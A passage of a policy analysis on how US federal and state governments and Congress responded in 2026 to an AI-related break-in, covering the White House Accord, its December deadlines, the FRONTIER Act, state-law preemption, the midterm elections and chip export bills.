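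Fortune (2026) reported two days later that outsiders would not know which models the framework covers, what thresholds it uses, or which "trusted partners" get early access to the strongest models. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is covered. There is a good reason to keep some of this secret, since a detailed test of hacking skills could help an attacker. But a smaller company can't prepare for a threshold it isn't allowed to see, and the public can't check whether officials changed the framework after the break-in.

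### The White House Accord

Trump signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The document is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, from a conservative news outlet, quotes most of the text. Each company promises to:

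- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and fixing any problems;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing this work and receiving the reports.

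The break-in probably influenced the Accord's wording. The first promise requires each company to "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The eight commitments that companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023 included no such specific promise. The Accord's requirements for an auditor and a board committee are also more definite than the 2023 promise of internal and external testing. But fewer companies signed the Accord, and Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed in 2023, did not.

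The Accord specifies who has promised to act and roughly what they will do, but not what counts as adequate control. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. Each company works with its own auditor, who assesses whether its controls operate "as intended", so a weak control could pass if it worked as the company had designed it. The Accord sets no penalty for breaking a promise. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

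Experts disagreed about whether the Accord was enough. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that companies should be trusted so much to police themselves after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard wanted legal liability and regulation instead. The Associated Press noted that the companies were already taking, or had previously promised, some of the measures. That makes the Accord easy to sign, but a company with only a vague internal process would still have to do something new to satisfy an outside auditor and a board committee.

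### The December deadlines

The September text set no dates. Officials and the six companies met on 3 December to add some, and the White House then published a statement on X, according to *EUA*, a report in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Jerusalem Post article carrying a Reuters report, quotes most of the commitments. The sentence about a roadmap appears in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

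| Deadline | What the companies undertook to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls in areas including cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards" for internal controls; "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

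Outsiders can check a promise with a deadline more easily than a general one. After 31 December, a reporter can ask each company who its auditor is, and even a refusal to answer would be informative.

The deadlines allow a company to hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards exist. This need not do much harm, because the auditor could spend that month learning how the company works. The content of the standards matters more, because if the signatories adopt a low minimum, an auditor could report full compliance while a model remained poorly contained. The companies will coordinate their work on the standards through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and nobody outside the industry has to approve the result.

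The commitment to hold a board meeting is the weakest, because a company that only has to "aim" for one can miss the date without violating the commitment.

### The responses by date

The table counts days from Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July. Negative numbers mark measures that officials signed before the disclosure, so the break-in can't have caused them.

| Day | Date in 2026 | Measure | Does it bind companies? | Did the text exist before July? | What it changed |
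|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −111 | 27 March | New York's amended RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes | Incident reports within 72 hours and a state office |
| −45 | 1 June | Executive Order 14409 | No, participation is voluntary | Yes | Told agencies to arrange tests of frontier models |
| −10 | 6 July | Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, in stages from January 2027 | Yes | Adds incident reports, then outside audits in 2028 |
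| 17 | 2 August | EU enforcement powers | Yes | Yes, in the AI Act of 2024 | The Commission can investigate and fine developers |
| 19 | 4 August | Review of the federal testing framework | No | Officials had been drafting it since June; the text is secret | Set terms for government tests before release |
| 39 | 24 August | First formal EU information requests | Companies have to answer | The power did | Asked about security, monitoring and training data |
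| 55 | 9 September | California's laws on AI auditors | Yes, for auditors | Yes, as bills | Criteria for verifiers and a future register |
| 71 | 25 September | US–China incident channel and dialogue | No | No published text known | Created a route for official contact |
| 75 | 29 September | White House Accord | No | Not known, though similar promises date from 2023 | Promised controls, auditors and board oversight |
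| 76 | 30 September | FTC official confirms inquiry | An investigation, not a rule | The inquiry was already open | Made the inquiry public |
| 80 | 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | No | Not known | A federal report due in early 2027 |
| 88 | 12 October | Britain considers incident-reporting amendments | No | The bill did, but not the announced change | Nothing until Parliament adopts it |
| 125 | 18 November | California's recommendations | No | Not known | Proposed standards, oversight and emergency measures |
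| 140 | 3 December | Deadlines under the Accord | No | No | Dates for auditors, standards and board reviews |

All the binding measures in the table are based on legal texts that predate the disclosure. The measures announced afterward that appear to be new are voluntary or only proposed.

### Whether prepared proposals moved first

One explanation, based on Kingdon's theory, is that officials facing a sudden problem had no time to write a new law, so they used what was ready. The EU already had its powers, and California's legislature already had bills on AI auditors.

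In Washington, having proposals ready helps explain which measures were available, but not which ones politicians chose. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint appeared alongside a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The Center for AI Policy had published a complete bill with emergency powers two years earlier. None of these had become law by December. A single page of voluntary promises did get signatures, and it needed far less preparation than a statute.

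Preparation may have had effects that the table doesn't show. A well-prepared group might have influenced the questions at a hearing without getting a law passed. Emails, meeting records and the dates on draft amendments would be better evidence of such influence than the groups' own accounts.

### Whether voluntary measures took the place of law

A second explanation is that the Accord gave politicians a way to show they had acted without regulating. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing". The vice president also preferred working with the companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. OpenAI signed the Accord only 20 days after calling for mandatory rules.

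However, the Accord could have replaced a law only if one was likely without it. The administration had opposed stricter federal rules long before the break-in. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, lists the elimination of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" among Trump's achievements. Trump may have offered the companies a voluntary agreement because he would not have supported a binding one.

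Legislators also kept working on bills after the Accord. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, listed several bipartisan proposals in Congress in late November for audits, incident reports and powers to suspend dangerous systems, none of which had passed. The Accord might make such a law easier to pass later. Crowell & Moring point out that a pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, shares many of the Accord's principles. Companies that already pay for auditors would also have less reason to oppose a duty to hire them. Companies had similarly adopted safety frameworks voluntarily before states required them.

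Evidence that the Accord replaced legislation would include legislators citing it when they withdrew support for a bill, or companies lobbying against mandatory audits by arguing that they already had voluntary ones. If the companies miss their January deadlines and neither the White House nor Congress responds, that would also suggest the Accord served mainly to relieve political pressure.

### Whether the break-in sped up existing processes

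A third explanation is that governments did what they were going to do anyway, only faster. There is good evidence that they would have acted anyway. The EU gained its powers on a date it had set years before. The White House finished its testing framework about two months after ordering it. The FTC had already opened its inquiry.

There is much less evidence that the break-in made governments act faster. The EU did not bring its date forward. Most of the two months of work on the framework came before OpenAI's disclosure, so that timeline doesn't suggest the break-in saved any time. The AI Office sent its first requests only 22 days after it gained the power to do so, which may reflect new urgency, but it had waited a year for its powers and may have had the questions ready.

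The break-in seems to have influenced what officials and companies discussed more than when governments acted. In Signé's terms, it had opened an agenda window but not yet a decision window. The clearest example of its influence is the Accord's promise about unintended hacking. OpenAI also asked for a stronger state law, and a British minister considered requiring incident reports.

No new statutes had passed 140 days after the break-in, partly because the Illinois and New York legislatures had ended their regular sessions in May and June, before it happened. Their next sessions begin in January 2027. After the SolarWinds hack, the federal law on reporting cyber incidents took more than a year to pass. The lack of new statutes so far is therefore weak evidence that the break-in will produce none.

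Better records could help distinguish between the three explanations. If the AI Office's June work plan scheduled its first requests for later in the autumn, the break-in sped them up. If California's auditor bills gained votes or stricter clauses after 16 July, the attention helped proposals that were already prepared. If neither the schedule nor the bills changed, both processes were going ahead as planned. A draft of the Accord from before July would weaken the case that the Accord was a response to the break-in, although its clause on hacking could still have been added later. The White House has not published earlier drafts of the Accord or the testing framework, so outsiders can't check either.

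In November more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the caucus will act as a rapid-response body when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence community to find out what happened and advise Congress. It could get information to legislators much faster than they got it in July. But a caucus cannot legally force a company to hand over its records, so its members would still need the developer's cooperation or a committee that can issue a subpoena.

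## Congress and the question of overriding state law, 2023 to December 2026

When House members formed their AI caucus in November 2026, Congress had discussed AI legislation for more than three years without passing a law on frontier developers. Members disagreed about what such a law should require, which committees should write it and whether it should replace laws states had already passed.

### Forums, a roadmap and too many committees

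In September 2023, AP's *Tech titans give senators advice on AI in a closed-door forum* reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, wanted to pass bipartisan AI legislation within a year. He held nine private "AI Insight Forums", where technology executives and others advised senators. In May 2024 he and his bipartisan working group published a roadmap that recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI. IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026) gives this figure as an annual amount, while WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* gives it as a three-year total.

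Bills on deceptive AI in elections and on safeguards for high-risk systems failed to become law while Schumer was Senate majority leader. He blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) partly blame the private meetings, which they say taught the press and the public too little for them to see why a law was needed. They had asked Schumer in June 2023 to hold public hearings, so they are defending their own earlier advice. Open hearings might have put more pressure on senators, but they would not have settled who should write the bill.

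A bill usually has to get through a committee before the whole chamber votes on it, and AI falls under many committees at once. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reported that Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, listed national security, biotechnology, energy, communications, financial markets and the workforce among the subjects involved. Working groups can bring these committees together to talk, but they can't pass a bill. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* observed that earlier groups had produced little beyond basic proposals and roadmaps.

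### Two attempts to stop the states

States passed AI laws while Congress was still debating the issue, and some Republicans and technology companies wanted Congress to stop them. Congress can override state law, which is called preemption, without replacing it. In 2025 a provision in the One Big Beautiful Bill, a large budget package, would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on the provision, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1.

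The margin probably overstates the opposition, since senators who liked the moratorium had little reason to vote for a provision that was about to lose. The moratorium also offered nothing in return for the state laws it would have blocked. The vote therefore shows that a ban on those terms was unpopular, but it is much weaker evidence about support for a ban that comes with federal duties.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the administration also failed to get preemption into a second bill that year. In December 2025 Trump turned to an executive order. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order used federal money as leverage, directing the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Colorado's attorney general threatened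 to sue. Separately, attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, objected to the Federal Communications Commission's efforts to preempt state AI laws.

The order did not stop the states from regulating frontier AI. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois enacted its law the following July.

### What the Great American AI Act would have required

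On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft that proposed a compromise between the states' critics and supporters. It would remove some of the states' power over AI developers for three years and impose federal duties on the largest developers.

The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) borrows heavily from California's SB 53. It uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Its definition of catastrophic risk is nearly identical and also covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Unlike California's law, it entirely exempts companies with revenue of $50 million or less.

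The draft would have required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and all covered developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It defined such incidents more broadly than the states do, counting any theft of model weights, any loss of control and any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures, whether or not anyone was hurt. The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably have qualified as a critical safety incident.

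The audit requirement went furthest beyond state law. A large developer would have had to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" every six months. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework, as Illinois auditors will. It would also check whether the framework met a benchmark of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the draft defined as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

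To illustrate how this test might work with invented figures, suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected damage is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet estimate such a chance to within a factor of ten, so two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions. The test would also allow a large risk to the public if the benefits were large enough, even if those benefits went mostly to other people.

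An auditor who found the precautions inadequate would recommend corrections. The developer would have to report which actions it had taken, "if any", so an adverse finding would not automatically stop a release. The federal center could refer the case to the attorney general. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a developer without a framework could owe $30 million after 30 days. State attorneys general could also sue if they had opted in to the system.

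The draft would have written the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. Congress would have had to appropriate the money separately. The draft would also have let the center charge fees to auditors and large developers.

Both the duties and the preemption were to expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Because large developers had a year to publish their first framework and hire an auditor, the main duties would have been in effect for only about two years before Congress had to decide whether they worked.

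### The fight over the draft's preemption clause

The draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but let states regulate how people use them. Trahan's office named two California laws that the draft would at least partly block, one on publishing summaries of training data and one on watermarks. The office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the clause could preempt all three frontier laws.

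The blog post *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, which supported the deal, noted that states would lose the power to regulate the development of any AI model. The federal duties, however, covered only frontier models. A smaller developer could therefore have escaped a state law without becoming subject to a federal one.

Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. ARI also ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". The opponents also included industry and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*,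 so some had quite different concerns.

### Eleven bills and the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors divided the draft because a single bill might have gone to as many as eight House committees. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the House Science Committee approved eleven bills in July that contained most of the package and covered subjects such as research, cybersecurity and education. None had reached the House floor by mid-September.

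The sponsors put the frontier rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and introduced it on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the narrower bill still went to two committees, the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Dividing the draft let the less contested parts advance but separated the safety rules from provisions that might have attracted more votes.

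*Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, sets out three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a framework; register; have a yearly compliance audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
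| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending | Have a licensed verifier continuously assess whether safeguards are adequate |

The spending test partly adopts Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of regulating companies by how much they invest in AI. But the bill also requires revenue, so a laboratory that spent billions and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and need neither a framework nor an audit, the gap Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to close.

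Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the June draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on the bill, welcomed this change after the July break-in. The definition of catastrophic risk now included help with developing a "cyber weapon", so it could cover a criminal who uses a model as a hacking tool, which California's wording appears to miss. But only the very largest companies would need an outside judgment on whether their safeguards were adequate. The June draft had required one for every developer with revenue above $500 million.

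A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, so a company could no longer comply by following a weak framework of its own choosing. The official could raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to amend the law to cover smaller training runs if they became dangerous.

The bill would also give the secretary of commerce an emergency power that the state laws lack. The secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless a new finding justified renewal. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

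No other federal official could restrict a frontier model by citing imminent catastrophic risk. This would give companies a published procedure instead of the improvised delays of summer 2026, though officials might still use export controls if they cited a different reason.

### Whether federal duties are worth the loss of state laws

The FRONTIER Act narrowed preemption to the subjects it regulates: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still pass laws on how people use AI, child protection and their own purchases. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the preemption clause targets. The summary mentions no expiry date for the clause, so it may displace fewer state laws than the earlier version but remain in force longer.

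The sponsors' main argument is uniformity. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard" and Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, warned of a "fifty-state patchwork". For frontier developers, a patchwork was mostly a future concern, because only three states had frontier AI laws and those laws were largely alike. Compliance would cost more if other states wrote their own tests or licensed their own auditors.

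OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* makes a stronger case based on what only the national government can do. Federal agencies have classified intelligence, experts on weapons and cyberattacks, and secure computers for testing models, which no state emergency agency can match. But this is an argument for federal testing, which could exist alongside state laws. For example, a federal laboratory can examine a model for weapons knowledge while Illinois requires the developer to hire an auditor.

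The best argument for preemption is political, because companies that face strict federal duties will want something in return, and so will the Republicans whose votes a bill needs. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the FRONTIER Act "not perfect" but wanted a bill that could pass and get signed. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that supports mandatory audits, had been concerned about the June draft. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, she called the new version the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its narrower preemption and audits.

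As written, the FRONTIER Act would impose stricter duties on the largest developers than any state law does. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, also values the bill's flexibility, because licensed verifiers could change their methods without Congress amending the law. That advantage depends on the Commerce Department licensing good verifiers and revoking the licences of bad ones. If an administration opposed to regulation neglected this, state attorneys general could still sue over violations, but they couldn't write better minimum requirements.

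States would also lose the ability to improve on one another's laws. Illinois added audits to California's text within a year, and a New York senator then proposed minimum standards for frameworks. If Congress had preempted such laws in 2025, it would have had fewer working examples to copy in 2026. The trade therefore looks good if the federal law starts strong and Congress keeps it up to date, but Congress's record on AI gives little reason to expect those updates.

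### The November 2026 election

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The new representatives include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56 percent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined two issues, a voter angry about electricity bills near a new data center would have given the same answer as one worried about a model escaping human control. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centers, which suggests that many had the first concern in mind. An AP-NORC poll in September asked more directly about the technology,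 and 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", but neither result shows which rules people would support.

### A federal minimum in place of a maximum

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act. According to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the bill would set a federal minimum and generally let states enforce laws that protect people at least as well. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

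The revision answers Carson's objection but takes away most of what companies were to get in return. Developers would not get uniform rules, because they would have to comply with any stricter state law as well as the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. The new Democratic majority may well find the revision easier to support, though it may well also be harder to turn into law.

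Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Press accounts up to 4 December report neither. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Other members of Congress have competing proposals. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released their own outline in November. Beyer also co-chairs the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write and advance bills. Representative Ted Lieu wants to require companies to be able to shut their systems down. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, has been working on a bill on catastrophic risks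 from AI-enabled nuclear and biological threats, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, has shown interest.

### Whether a new committee would help

Several Senate Democrats wanted a special committee to bring such proposals together. Ruben Gallego and Luján asked for one in September. In November John Hickenlooper put the idea to both candidates for Democratic leader, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both chambers and promised to pursue basic safety legislation within 100 days. Schumer, who had not said where he stood, won the leadership vote on 1 December.

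Committee leaders were less keen. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details. Cruz, the outgoing chairman of the Commerce Committee, said that moving the issue out of existing committees "makes no sense". In the House, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers had not agreed on a Senate committee or on preemption.

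Luján's committee would hold hearings, recommend policy and coordinate the existing committees. Unlike a temporary working group, it could build lasting expertise. But bills would still have to pass through the existing committees, which avoids a fight over jurisdiction but leaves the main cause of delay in place. A committee with the power to write legislation would be more useful but would meet far more resistance.

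### The votes a law would need in 2027

The Democrats' majorities are enough to pass a bill in the House, but in the Senate opponents can usually block a vote by filibuster, which takes 60 votes to end. Trump can veto a bill that passes both chambers, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each. The figures in the table are for votes in which every member takes part and every Democrat supports the bill.

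| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 259 | 31 |

The House figure could fall slightly, because Lau and colleagues' count leaves three seats unassigned. Every Democrat who votes no adds one to the number of Republicans needed.

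Four Republican senators seem within reach for a bill limited to catastrophic risk. Cruz has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on it, and Republicans have sponsored several of the House proposals. Winning the eleven needed to override a veto would be much harder, because they would be voting against a president of their own party. The 99–1 vote in 2025 shows that senators can unite against preemption, but that vote kept state laws in force without placing new requirements on AI companies.

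Trump's position therefore matters more than the filibuster. He has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, though he has also spoken in favour of kill switches. He might sign a narrow bill on emergency shutdowns, but probably not one that sets strict minimum standards without preempting state law. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to AP that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework, but that framework mostly covers issues other than frontier safety, such as child protection and electricity costs.

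Outside groups are trying to change these calculations. In early December, one called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development.

### Chip exports and the annual defense bill

Proposals can also become law as part of a bill that Congress is almost certain to pass. The best-known example is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy and has passed every year for the last half century. A member who dislikes one provision has to decide whether it justifies voting against the whole bill.

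Lawmakers twice tried this route to limit AI chip sales to China, with different results. In 2025 the Gain AI Act would have given American buyers first claim on scarce chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied against it with White House backing, and negotiators removed it from the final defense bill.

In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by July lawmakers were moving to put three export measures into the next defense bill. But the version of the bill that the House passed had no comparable provisions.

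On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. She was a former executive of a major Nvidia customer already accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Huang admitted an affair and resigned on 12 November, but the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied for him. On 1 December he conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

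Leaders of both parties now backed export limits. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee and was the last lawmaker whose consent the bills needed, gave it on 3 December, shortly before Huang testified to his committee. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes the three measures:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. Lau and colleagues had described an updated version with a permanent ban.
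- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced chips sent overseas.
- The Match Act would tighten limits on the machines that make chips, after a period of negotiation with allies.

While negotiators were settling the defense bill, the scandal weakened the company that had defeated a similar measure a year earlier. This helped these texts, though the scandal did not produce them. The coming change of majority also helped, because it gave Republican leaders a reason to set the terms before January.

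Frontier safety rules lack some of these advantages. The chip bills had overwhelming committee support before the scandal, and they concern a rival country more than the conduct of American laboratories. Adding them to the defense bill did not bypass the committees, since Scott could have stopped them until the end. A finished FRONTIER Act might pass as part of a defense bill in 2027, but only if the chairs with jurisdiction had already agreed on preemption.

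As of 4 December, the chip measures were not yet law. Negotiators expected to release the final defense package within days. Both chambers still had to pass it, and Trump had to sign it.
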